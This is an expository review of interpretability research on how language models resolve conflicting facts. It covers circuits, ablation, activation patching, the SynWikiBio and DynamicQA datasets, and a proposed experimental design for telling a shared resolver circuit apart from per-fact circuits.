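# Whether Language Models Resolve Conflicting Facts with One Shared Circuit or with a Separate Circuit for Each Fact

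## Knowledge conflicts, circuits and how researchers intervene on them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Training on very large collections of text stores facts in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call these stored facts parametric knowledge, or memory for short. A knowledge conflict occurs when a model has access to two incompatible answers to the same factual question. The model still gives one answer, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, offers two possible explanations of how. One shared circuit may resolve every such conflict, or each answer may have its own circuit, with the stronger signal determining the output and no separate component selecting between them.

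### Kinds of conflict

In a context–memory conflict, a statement in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. For example, a model given the prompt "The Colosseum is in Paris. The Colosseum is in the city of" could answer "Rome" from training or "Paris" from the prompt. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) traces such conflicts mainly to facts that changed after training ended and to misinformation in retrieved documents or users' messages.

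In an intra-memory conflict, a model's weights hold two conflicting answers, both learned in training. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, produced such conflicts by training models further on invented biographies. In one biography, a man named Niels Cavalli attends the "University of Ukopnwm", and in a nearly identical one he attends the "University of Ohfgrgr". The test prompt repeats the opening of his biography and stops at "University of", so nothing in it favours either answer. Outside the laboratory, such conflicts are most likely for facts that change over time and facts that people dispute, which Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, contrasts with static facts that have only one version.

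Xu and colleagues define intra-memory conflict as a model giving different answers when a user rephrases the question. They list randomness in how a model picks its words among the causes, so inconsistent answers alone do not prove that the weights hold two conflicting facts. A third kind of conflict, which *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* calls inter-context conflict, occurs between two passages in the same prompt.

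### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position in the text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. When two answers conflict, the model is therefore more likely to produce the one whose next token has the higher logit. Pham and colleagues chose their invented names so that the first token identifies the university, so the tokens to compare after "University of" are "Uk" and "Oh".

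A language model passes its input through a stack of layers to produce logits. GPT-2 XL, an open model from 2019 often used in this research, has 48 layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds its own vector to this one. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, with layers affecting one another only through what they add to it.

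Attention heads and MLP blocks do the adding. An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. One set of weights determines how much the head attends to each earlier token, and another determines what it copies. GPT-2 XL has 25 heads in each layer, 1,200 in all, and the heads within a layer work in parallel without affecting each other. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block transforms the information at a single position and moves nothing between tokens. Elhage and colleagues developed their framework on small models without MLP blocks, and acknowledged making much less progress in understanding these blocks. Research on conflicts shows some of the same imbalance. For instance, the interventions in *Where Knowledge Collides* target only attention.

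Because every component adds to the stream, the vector *h* that reaches the end of the stack is a sum of outputs, one from each component *c*, with the initial token vector counted as a component too:

$$h = \sum_c \delta_c$$

To get logits, the model normalises this vector (LN, for layer normalisation), multiplies it by a fixed matrix *W*, the unembedding, and adds a constant *b*. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and adding up, so the logit of a token *t* splits into one contribution per component:

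$$y(t) = [\mathrm{LN}(h)\,W](t) + b(t) \;\approx\; \sum_c [\mathrm{LN}(\delta_c)\,W](t) + b(t)$$

If one head contributes 3 to "Uk" and 1 to "Oh", it pushes the model two units towards Ukopnwm, and the same subtraction works for every component. The split is only approximate because layer normalisation rescales the vector by a factor that depends on the whole vector. Researchers usually calculate that factor from the complete vector and apply it to each part. Pham and colleagues put the remaining error at no more than 0.0001.

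The split measures only what each component adds directly to the final vector, so a small error in the sum does not make it a full account of causes. It attributes little or no effect to a head that works by changing the output of later heads, and a component that resolves conflicts might well work that way.

### Circuits

Researchers can draw a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge runs from one component to a later one that takes in what the earlier one added to the residual stream. A circuit is a small subgraph that accounts for a given behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit operationally, as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. Under that definition, two different subgraphs could both qualify, and which one a researcher finds depends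 partly on the search method.

Evidence for a circuit can show that its components are necessary for a behaviour or that they are sufficient for it. Components are necessary if disrupting them breaks the behaviour, and sufficient if restoring them alone brings it back in a run that lacked it. Neither property implies the other. If either of two heads can supply "Rome" without help, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. If the answer depends on both heads, each is necessary but neither is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call these OR and AND arrangements and point to both in real transformers. Redundant backup heads form an OR, and a head that depends on an earlier head forms an AND. Makou and colleagues note in their literature review that many published circuits do not pass strict tests of both properties.

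### The logit lens

The logit lens is a way of looking at a model without changing it. It takes the residual stream after some intermediate layer, skips all the remaining layers, and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding straight away:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\,W$$

The output is what the network would predict if it ended at layer ℓ. Computing this at every layer shows the depth at which "Uk" overtakes "Oh", but it cannot show whether later layers use that information.

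The logit lens is also misleading on some models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that on BLOOM and OPT 125M its top prediction was often just the input token in more than half the layers. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was systematically biased towards certain tokens, by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits. Their remedy, the tuned lens, applies a small trained correction for each layer before the unembedding.

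### Ablation

To learn whether a component matters, researchers have to intervene on it. In ablation, they remove its output and measure how the answer changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside the network.

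If ablating a component spoils the model's answer, the model depended on that component for those prompts, but the result doesn't show what the component contributed. While a model completes "The Colosseum is in", its activations (the values that its components compute) encode that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence concerns a location. Losing any of these could spoil the answer. Ablation can also push a network into a state unlike any that arises on ordinary text. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for this kind of analysis, associates this risk especially with zero ablation.

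A weak effect is also hard to interpret, because some models have backup heads that take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which the backups compensated for about 70 percent of the lost contribution, so an important head can look like a minor one.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from another run, which lets the researcher control what changes. In the standard example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one component's output with the saved value, lets the run continue, and compares the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" with those from the unpatched run. Repeating this for every component shows where the landmark's identity affects the prediction. The patched component can be as large as the whole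 residual stream at one layer or as small as a single neuron. A variant called path patching lets the change reach only one chosen later component, which separates a head's direct effect from its indirect effect through other components.

The direction of the swap determines what it tests. Noising puts values from a corrupted prompt into a clean run to test whether a component is necessary. Denoising puts clean values into a corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone (an OR arrangement), noising one head at a time misses both, because the other still produces the answer. If the answer requires both heads (an AND arrangement), denoising one at a time misses both.

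Denoising can also mislead researchers about where a model does something, because a clean value from a late layer already reflects clean values in all the layers before it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Denoising finds only the neuron, although the head is just as necessary. So when patching a late layer flips an answer, the decisive step may have happened earlier.

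Patching also detects only what differs between the two runs. Swapping activations between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden finds components that handle the person but misses components that register only that the answer is a country. Similarly, if both prompts contain a conflict, patching may show no effect for a component that does the same thing in every conflict, as a component of a shared circuit might. Finding such a component requires a comparison run without the conflict. For intra-memory conflicts, one way to get this comparison is cross-model activation patching, which takes the replacement activations from a sister model trained without the contradiction.

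Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a successful intervention establishes only an effect under the tested conditions. If ablating a circuit changes the model's behaviour on a set of prompts, that is evidence about that intervention on those prompts. It does not uniquely identify the circuit as the mechanism or guarantee the same effect on new inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, calls for several results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples. Transfer tests check the last of these by applying a circuit found on one set of inputs to another set.

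### Attribution scores

Patching needs a separate run of the model for every component it tests, and a large model has far more edges than components. Attribution scores estimate the effects much faster. The method computes the gradient of the output, meaning how steeply the output responds to a tiny change in each activation, and multiplies it by the difference between the two runs:

$$\text{estimated effect} \approx (a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{original}}) \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{output}}{\partial a}$$

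Here *a* is the activation under test, and the output is usually the difference between two logits. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every component. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores edges this way. EAP-IG refines it by averaging gradients over several steps between the two inputs, because the output rarely changes linearly between them.

The scores are good for ranking components to test with a real patching experiment. They are estimates and can be wrong when a small change and a full replacement have different effects. Makou and colleagues also point to research in which the scores varied a great deal from one input to the next, which makes it harder to compare the circuits of two individual facts.

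### The standard account of factual recall

Researchers used these tools to develop a widely used account of how a model retrieves a fact when there is no conflict. In 2022 Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject of a factual prompt by adding random noise to its token vectors, then restored internal states one by one to see which ones recovered the right answer. Their results pointed to MLP blocks in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. The method is sensitive to the noise level. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, slightly weaker noise can leave the model able to answer anyway. In 2023 Geva and colleagues gave a fuller account, in which MLP blocks add many of the subject's attributes to its representation, and attention heads in later layers extract the requested attribute and carry it to the final position.

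Researchers at Google DeepMind studied how the model Pythia 2.8B recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes. The first two layers combine the parts of a name at its last token. The MLP blocks of the next five layers then look up the athlete, even when the prompt contains only the name. Later heads, especially head 20 in layer 16, pass the sport on. When the researchers replaced everything from layer 16 onwards at the name position with a linear readout built from that head's weights, accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 percent. The head affected the answer both directly and through several other important heads. The test covered a single relation with three possible answers, and included only athletes for whom the model already gave the right sport a probability above one half.

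Later work has qualified the role of the MLP blocks. Augenstein reports that removing most of the MLP neurons her group examined barely changed the predictions, and she suggests that attention weights may hold part of the knowledge. The account also describes subjects with one answer each, whereas Niels Cavalli has two. The MLP blocks might enrich his name with both universities, with different heads extracting each one, or some component might intervene before either reaches the output.

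## What one shared circuit and separate circuits each predict

Each hypothesis combines a claim about whether different facts use the same components with a claim about whether any component selects between answers. Because one claim could be true without the other, there are more than two positions to test. For example, many facts could pass through the same heads without any head selecting between answers.

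### Promoting an answer and choosing between answers

A promoter is a component that raises the logit of an answer, whether or not a rival answer is present. A head that reads "Colosseum" and raises the logit of "Rome" is a promoter, and so is a head that copies "Paris" from the prompt. A resolver is a component whose function is to choose between competing answers, whatever those answers are. It responds to the conflict itself or to some sign of which source to trust. It could lower the losing answer's logit directly or weaken the heads that promote it.

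Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, divide the task into three steps: extracting the answer from memory, extracting the answer from the prompt, and deciding which to give. They point out that earlier studies looked for heads that promote each answer and did not focus on whether or how the model mediates between them. Their own training prompts include an instruction such as "Ignore the context", which the model has to use when deciding. An ordinary conflict comes with no instruction, so the deciding step may not need its own component, because adding up the contributions to each answer's logit and taking the largest total already selects an answer.

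A group of MLP neurons called entropy neurons may affect the choice without promoting an answer. They change how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens, but have little effect on how the tokens rank. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) ablated twelve of them in the last layer of the model Phi-1.5, using prompts such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Where the model had given neither answer before the ablation, 2.5 percent of cases switched to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.3 percent after ablating random neurons. Where it had given the answer from memory, only 0.4 percent switched, compared with 0.2 percent for random neurons. The neurons seem to suppress copying from the prompt, but they rarely determined which of the two competing answers the model gave.

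### A worked example

Suppose two models receive the prompt "The Colosseum is in Paris. The Colosseum is in the city of". The table gives invented contributions to the logits of the two answers, Paris and Rome.

| Component | Model without a resolver (Rome / Paris) | Model with a resolver (Rome / Paris) |
|---|---|---|
| Head A, recalls the landmark's city | 3 / 0 | 5 / 0 |
| Head B, copies the city in the prompt | 0 / 4 | 0 / 4 |
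| Head C, raises all city names | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Head D, lowers the remembered answer when the prompt contradicts it | absent | −2 / 0 |
| **Total** | **4 / 5** | **4 / 5** |

Both models answer "Paris", with a probability of 73 percent if "Rome" is the only competing token. In the model without a resolver, "Paris" wins because its promoters add up to more than those for "Rome". In the model with a resolver, "Rome" would win by 6 to 5 without head D.

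Testing more prompts doesn't show whether a model has the resolver, head D. Without the false sentence, heads B and D contribute nothing, and both models answer "Rome", by 4 to 1 without the resolver and by 6 to 1 with it. A model without head D would produce the same logits as the model with it on both prompts if head A contributed 5 when the false sentence was absent and 3 when it was present. This could easily happen, because a head's attention weights sum to one and extra text can draw attention away from the landmark.

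The same argument works for any set of prompts. Let *m* be the memory answer's total from its promoters, *c* the prompt answer's total, and *r* the amount a resolver subtracts from the memory answer. The logits are then

$$y_{\text{memory}} = m - r, \qquad y_{\text{prompt}} = c$$

A model whose promoters supply *m* − *r* directly produces the same logits without a separate resolver, so behaviour alone cannot distinguish the hypotheses. At least in the example, researchers can tell them apart by intervening on individual heads. Removing head D changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome" but does not affect the prompt without a conflict, whereas removing head A destroys the model's knowledge of where the Colosseum is.

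Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, give a mathematical example of a conflict settled without a resolver. Their transformer has two layers with one head each. It can perform two tasks, recalling a stored fact about a subject and repeating the token that followed a trigger word earlier in the text. When a prompt calls for both, the head in layer 2 retrieves both answers at once. The constants *C*₁ and *C*₂ set how strongly it attends to the token to be copied and to the subject, and *C*₃ and *C*₄ set how strongly it writes out the corresponding answers. The stored fact wins when

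$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

and otherwise the copied token wins. The exponentials come from the softmax inside attention. Nothing in the model compares the two answers.

In this tiny model, ablating the layer 1 head can flip the answer even though that head doesn't resolve the conflict. It only passes along information about the preceding token, which the layer 2 head uses for copying. Without that information, the layer 2 head only recalls facts, so the answer flips if copying had determined it. A flipped answer is therefore not enough to identify a resolver.

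### The additive account of recall

Summation also seems to do much of the work when there is no conflict. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, argue that models recall facts additively, which they define by three conditions:

- Several components independently and directly raise the logit of the correct answer.
- These components differ in kind, meaning that they raise and lower different sets of tokens.
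- Their contributions add up on the correct answer, even if some of them would put another token first on their own.

They illustrate this with a model that tells whether a number is divisible by 6, though no part of it tests for that directly. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and "false" always scores 1.5. For 12, "true" scores 2, so the model answers "true". For 8, "true" scores only 1, so the model answers "false".

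In Pythia 2.8B, Chughtai and colleagues found four mechanisms that contribute to the answer, all acting at the last token of the prompt. Subject heads attend to the subject and raise the scores of its attributes, such as "Italy" and "Rome" for "The Colosseum". Relation heads attend to the wording of the question and raise the scores of possible answers, such as "Italy", "Spain" and other countries for "is in the country of". Mixed heads do both, and MLP blocks raise the scores of many answers of the type the question asks for. The model answers "Italy" because both the subject and the relation support it. To sort the heads, the researchers split each head's contribution by the token it came from. They classed a head as a subject head if its average contribution from the subject was more than ten times that from the relation, and as a relation head if the reverse held.

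The subject heads often extract attributes that the question did not ask for. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of these heads still raises the logit for "basketball". Ordinary recall therefore involves competing candidates, and the model can select among them by adding up the contributions to each. A second stored university could be one more candidate in the sum, so the additive account does not require a resolver.

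However, the results from Chughtai and colleagues do not rule out a shared resolver. "Basketball" scores lower in the Jordan example because the relation heads raise the logits of countries. In a knowledge conflict, both answers fit the subject and the relation, so this mechanism does not favor one university over the other. The study also used a small handwritten set of facts that the model knew, with no contradictions to resolve. And it mainly measured direct contributions to the logits, not effects that pass through other heads.

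### Four positions

The broadest shared-circuit view is that one mechanism chooses between answers in every conflict. Minder and colleagues come closest to it, claiming that a single direction in the residual stream controls whether a model follows the prompt or its memory. But their claim covers only context–memory conflicts. When both universities are stored in the weights, favouring memory over the prompt doesn't determine which one the model gives, because both answers come from memory.

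A more modest position is that a model has several local resolvers, each handling one kind of conflict or one relation, such as capitals or sports. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, provide some evidence for this. They measured how much more often a model accepts a false claim when the prompt presents it as definite rather than as a rumour. On questions about what objects are made of, exchanging activations along a direction learned from such questions closed 57 percent of this gap, while a direction learned from questions about colours closed 9 percent. This suggests that control over the choice is at least partly task-specific, although a direction can affect the choice without being part of a resolver.

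In the shared extraction heads view, the same heads retrieve answers for many facts, but their signals differ from fact to fact, and the stronger signal determines the answer. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes memory heads, which recall stored answers, and context heads, which retrieve answers from the prompt. It calls these heads "universal" because heads found using facts about capitals also worked on other relations. Many facts can share these heads without sharing a mechanism that resolves conflicts between them. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes the choice to a handful of heads, which it classifies by how strongly each favours the prompt's answer or the stored one. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is also close to this position, since it studies how either recall or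 copying comes to dominate the final prediction.

Heads may not divide neatly into these roles. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced Ortu and colleagues' finding of specialised heads in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, but found much less specialisation in Llama 3.1 8B. Li and colleagues found heads in Gemma that favoured the prompt's answer in one form of conflict and memory in another. Both results make it less reliable to label a head with a fixed role, but different facts could still share heads.

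Finally, each fact may have its own fully separate circuit, with no resolver. Pham and colleagues come closest to this view. They found no readily discoverable universal circuit, but stress that one could still exist. The invented biographies cover 1,000 people with two conflicting versions each, so there are more conflicting facts than heads in GPT-2 XL, and the facts cannot each have whole heads to themselves. A per-fact circuit would have to be a distinctive combination of heads and neurons, or a distinctive use of components that other facts also need.

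### Per fact, per answer and per relation

A fact links a subject, a relation and an answer, as in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of basketball". A component specific to this fact would help with Jordan but not with Kobe Bryant, who also played basketball. A component specific to the answer would help with both players. A component specific to the relation would help with athletes in any sport, including tennis and golf.

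Chughtai and colleagues found examples of the broader types. Head 17 in layer 22 extracts "basketball" and no other sport, so it is specific to one answer. Relation heads raise the scores of many possible answers to the same type of question, and some serve more than one relation, such as head 31 in layer 13, which is important for both sports and countries. How specialised the heads are may also depend on the relation. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the range of answers a relation allows predicts how concentrated its features are in individual heads.

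Researchers can easily confuse circuits that are separate for each answer with circuits that are separate for each fact. Pham and colleagues selected heads by how much each head contributed to the first token of a university's name, and different people in their data share universities. A head that seems specific to the fact that Niels Cavalli attended Ukopnwm may therefore be used for everyone who studied there. Finding different heads for his two universities supports separate circuits for each answer. To show that each fact has its own circuit, researchers would have to find different circuits for two people who attended the same university.

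*Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) reports circuits for whole types of knowledge and compares their performance on test facts with that of the full model and of random circuits. If such a circuit works on facts that weren't used to find it, that is evidence against the view that every fact has its own circuit. Only tests on other relations can show whether the circuit is specific to one relation or more general. Li and colleagues ran such tests using Jin and colleagues' method. Heads identified on capitals also worked for official languages but not for company headquarters, so the heads were shared by some relations but not all.

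### Predictions

The table shows what each position predicts in its pure form. "Clean recall" means answering a factual question when nothing conflicts.

| Position | Overlap across facts | Effect of ablating the shared part | Damage to clean recall | Does a circuit found on one fact work on another? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal resolver | The resolver is the same for all facts; promoters may differ | The choice changes in every kind of conflict | Little or none | The resolver works for any fact and any kind of conflict |
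| Local resolvers | High within a relation or kind of conflict, low between them | The choice changes only within that group | Little or none | Only within the group |
| Shared extraction heads | High, though the signals differ | One or both answers weaken across many facts | Large for memory heads, small for context heads | The same heads matter, but activations from one fact carry that fact's answer |
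| Separate circuits, no resolver | Low, apart from general language processing | No shared part is specific to conflicts | Removing a fact's circuit damages mainly that fact | No |

A resolver and a set of shared extraction heads both predict overlap and transfer, so those results cannot distinguish between them. Clean recall is more informative, because removing a resolver should not affect recall when there is only one answer. Jin and colleagues did not explore the side effects of removing heads. Li and colleagues later removed heads to make models favor memory over the prompt, and measured clean recall across six relations. Average accuracy fell from 78.1 to 61.2 percent in Gemma, but only from 82.5 to 80.6 percent in Llama 2, and it rose from 78.7 to 80.7 percent in Llama 3. The Gemma result suggests that the removed heads also helped with ordinary recall.

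The two Llama results are harder to interpret, because removing either a resolver or a pure context head can leave clean recall unharmed. A context head has nothing to copy when a question comes with no accompanying statement. To distinguish the two, a researcher could state a fact about an invented landmark and then ask about it. The model would have no stored answer to conflict with the statement, so it would still answer correctly without a resolver, but it would lose the answer without the context head.

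Low overlap is also weaker evidence against a universal resolver than it seems. Suppose the circuits for two facts contain 30 heads each and share only one, a resolver that settles both conflicts. Together they contain 59 different heads, so their overlap is 1/59, or less than 2 percent. The two circuits would look almost entirely separate by this measure.

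## Building a set of conflicts that can separate the two hypotheses

Before comparing circuits, researchers need a set of conflicts in which the model could plausibly give either answer, along with matching cases that contain no conflict. Some conflicts should have a subject, a relation or an answer in common, so that researchers can tell which of these a shared component depends on.

### Three sources of conflicts

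The easiest way to create a conflict is to put a false statement in the prompt. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) used prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They paired each of 218 countries with nearly every other country's capital, which gave 47,299 prompts. Deleting the false sentence gives a matching prompt without a conflict.

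These prompts create a conflict only if the model has memorised the true answer. When Fouilhé and colleagues asked about book authors without any false statement, GPT-2 and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters gave no correct answers. If such a model repeats a false author from the prompt, it isn't overriding a memorised fact. The results also depend on the prompt's wording. Qwen3-14B favoured the memorised capital in 0 percent of prompts with the question format above, but in 95 percent when they ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Researchers who use only one wording could badly misjudge how much a model relies on memory.

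Researchers can also train contradictory facts into a model, or collect real facts that people dispute or that change over time.

| Source of conflicts | What researchers control | What they don't control |
|---|---|---|
| False statements in prompts | The wording, the false answer and a matching prompt without it | Whether the model stores the true answer, and how strongly |
| Contradictory facts trained into a model | Both answers, how often the model sees each, and a sister model without the contradiction | Whether this training produces the same circuits as ordinary pretraining |
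| Disputed or changing facts | Which questions to ask | How often, and in what form, the model met each answer in training |

Real facts are still worth including. Augenstein reports that synthetic datasets exaggerate how often models reject the text they are given, and that knowledge conflicts are rare in text retrieved from real sources.

### SynWikiBio

SynWikiBio is the dataset of invented biographies that includes Niels Cavalli. Pham and colleagues had GPT-4o invent names, discarded those that appeared in OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training text, and kept 2,000. Each person has a birth date, birth place, university, major, company and place of work. The 50 birth places, 25 universities and 32 companies are random strings, which the researchers also checked against OpenWebText. No two of these strings share a first token.

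The same check is less reassuring for the other three models in the study, Qwen3-4B, OPT-2.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, because their training data is not public. "Ukopnwm" is unlikely to appear in that data, but a plausible name like Niels Cavalli might.

Half of the 2,000 people have a second biography that contradicts the first about either the university or the company, chosen at random. The full set contains 3,000 biographies, and the clean set omits the 1,000 second biographies. The researchers trained one copy of each base model on the full set (the mixed model) and another on the clean set (the clean model). Both copies start from the same weights and are trained on biographies of the same people, so differences in how they complete Cavalli's biography should come mainly from the contradiction.

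However, the mixed model is also trained on more text and on more mentions of the invented universities and companies. To check whether this mattered, Pham and colleagues reassigned the facts in the contradictory biographies to new people and trained another clean model. Patching from either clean model gave nearly identical results in GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-4B.

Cavalli's two biographies differ in major as well as university. He majors in Economics at Ukopnwm in one and in Finance at Ohfgrgr in the other, because the dataset treats a university and a major as a pair, as it does a company and a place of work. The test prompt doesn't mention the major, but the mixed model has still learned two linked contradictions. Components that help it recall "Economics" could therefore show up in a circuit for "Ukopnwm". Keeping the major the same in both biographies would avoid this.

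The conflicts also cover only two relations, and the models learned them in an unusual way. GPT-2 XL was trained on the biographies 40 times, whereas conflicting claims in pretraining data are scattered among unrelated text. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their conflicts may differ from natural ones.

### DynamicQA

DynamicQA contains 5,689 questions about real facts. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, sorted them into three groups using the edit histories of Wikipedia and its sister database, Wikidata:

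- **Static facts** (2,500 questions) have no recorded changes in Wikidata.
- **Temporal facts** (2,495) have more than one edit, up to a maximum of 23.
- **Disputable facts** (694) come from Wikipedia articles on controversial topics, where one editor changed a word and another changed it back.

Each question comes with two versions of a Wikipedia passage that support different answers. For disputable facts, both versions come from the edit history. For static and temporal facts, the researchers replaced the original answer with a similar name. Human annotators checked the disputable questions but agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

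Edit counts are a rough guide to whether a fact changes. In *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) found that 1,369 of the 2,495 temporal facts had an edit count of just 2, the lowest that qualifies a fact as temporal. Such edits may only correct an error or substitute a synonym. The static and temporal groups also use the same relations, including who directed a film, which doesn't change.

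Pham and colleagues adapted DynamicQA by treating its passages like biographies. They trained mixed models on 2,000 passages, 1,000 of them conflicting, and clean models on the rest. They compared whole answers rather than first tokens, which avoids confusing names that begin the same way.

The adapted conflicts are only partly natural, since many of the competing answers are substitutes that the model learned in extra training. The clean model may also contain conflicts. A base model's training data already covers several US presidents, and removing a passage from later training doesn't erase what the model learned about them. The model may barely store other original answers. When Dey and colleagues tested three models of about 7 billion parameters without giving them any passages, the models answered only 12 to 23 percent of the static and temporal questions correctly. Any of these differences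 could have contributed to Pham and colleagues' finding that their interventions were less effective on DynamicQA than on SynWikiBio.

### Is a head specific to a fact or to an answer?

SynWikiBio has far more people than answers. Its original biographies link 2,000 people to 25 universities, or about 80 people per university, and the contradictory biographies add about 20 more to each. Each company has about 63 people from the original biographies and 16 from the contradictory ones. A head that promotes the university Ukopnwm for Niels Cavalli could therefore do the same for about a hundred people.

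This can make shared circuits look like per-fact circuits. Suppose every university has its own heads, which the model uses for everyone linked to that university. About 500 of the conflicts concern universities. If a researcher picks two of them at random, the probability that they have no university in common is

$$\frac{23}{25} \times \frac{22}{24} \approx 0.84$$

In 84 percent of comparisons, the two circuits would share no university-specific heads. The average overlap would be low, as the per-fact hypothesis predicts, even though each set of heads is used for about a hundred people.

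Researchers could check for this with the existing data. Each university appears in about 40 conflicts, so most people with a university conflict should match another person whose conflict involves the same two universities. If overlap rises sharply when two conflicts involve the same universities, the heads are probably specific to answers.

However, SynWikiBio cannot separate the relation from the type of answer, because its questions about employers never have a university as the answer. A head that works for every university might be responding to the question or to the type of name that answers it.

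### A crossed design

A crossed design varies the subject, the relation and the answers independently. The prompts from Fouilhé and colleagues partly do this by pairing each country with many false capitals, but each country has only one remembered capital. Invented facts allow full crossing if the same names can answer more than one question. University names are suitable because people both study and work at universities.

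For example, researchers could invent 10 universities and 900 people, and give each person two conflicting answers about where they studied and two about where they work. Ten universities form 45 pairs. Each pair would supply the conflicting answers about where 20 people studied and, assigned independently, about where 20 people work. Another 900 people with no contradictions would serve as controls.

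The table takes Cavalli's conflict over whether he studied at Ukopnwm or Ohfgrgr and compares it with five others.

| Conflict to compare | What it has in common with Cavalli's | What high overlap would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Where Cavalli works, with two other universities as answers | Subject | Components specific to the person |
| Where someone else studied, with two other universities | Relation | Components specific to the relation |
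| Where someone else works, with the same two universities | Answers | Components specific to the answers |
| Where someone else studied, with the same two universities | Relation and answers | Circuits that are not specific to one person's fact |
| Where someone else works, with two other universities | Only the presence of a conflict | A general component, possibly a resolver |

Any two prompts will share some language processing, so researchers should compare each overlap with the overlap between similar prompts about people in the control group. A component that appears in the last row but not in the controls would be a good candidate for a resolver.

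The table leaves out conflicts with the same subject and relation but different answers, because Cavalli would then need four universities. Researchers could instead train several mixed models from the same base and rotate the universities among people. The rotation would also show whether a result depends on a particular token such as "Uk". Training can produce different circuits even from identical data, so researchers should also repeat one run with the biographies in a different order.

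Researchers can also use the control group to create context–memory conflicts. If a control has only ever attended Ukopnwm, they can put "Ohfgrgr" in the prompt. The same model would then face the same two answers in both kinds of conflict, and a universal resolver should be active in both.

### Matching the strength of stored facts

If ablating a shared head lowers the winning answer's logit by 2 in every conflict, the answer flips where the winner leads by 1 but not where it leads by 3. A researcher who counts only flips would wrongly conclude that the head matters for some facts and not for others. Researchers who keep only the heads with large contributions may also underestimate overlap, because they can miss a shared head on facts that the model stores weakly.

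Showing a model both answers equally often does not make them equally strong for each person. In GPT-2 XL's mixed model, the probabilities of the two answers differed by an average of 27 percentage points, ignoring direction, and many individual conflicts were lopsided. When Pham and colleagues let differences in opposite directions cancel out, the average was only 1.7 points, so neither set of biographies had much of an advantage overall.

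Researchers should therefore measure the gap for each conflict and compare conflicts with similar gaps. They should also measure the strength of each answer without the competing one, because two strong answers can have the same gap as two weak ones. For SynWikiBio, this would require training a second clean model on only the contradictory biographies. For conflicts created in the prompt, researchers can ask the question without the false statement.

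### What predicts which source wins

Estimating strength from a fact's popularity or how often the fact changes would take less work than measuring it directly. Several studies have tested how these properties affect context–memory conflicts.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, answered 450 questions and then read a sentence giving a different answer. For each one-unit rise in the logarithm of page views, the odds of switching to the new answer fell by 31 to 40 percent (regression coefficients of −0.38 to −0.50). Llama 4 Maverick switched answers on 85 percent of questions in the least popular third but only 54 percent in the most popular third. Gemini 2.5 Flash's switching rate barely changed, from 96.0 to 94.5 percent.

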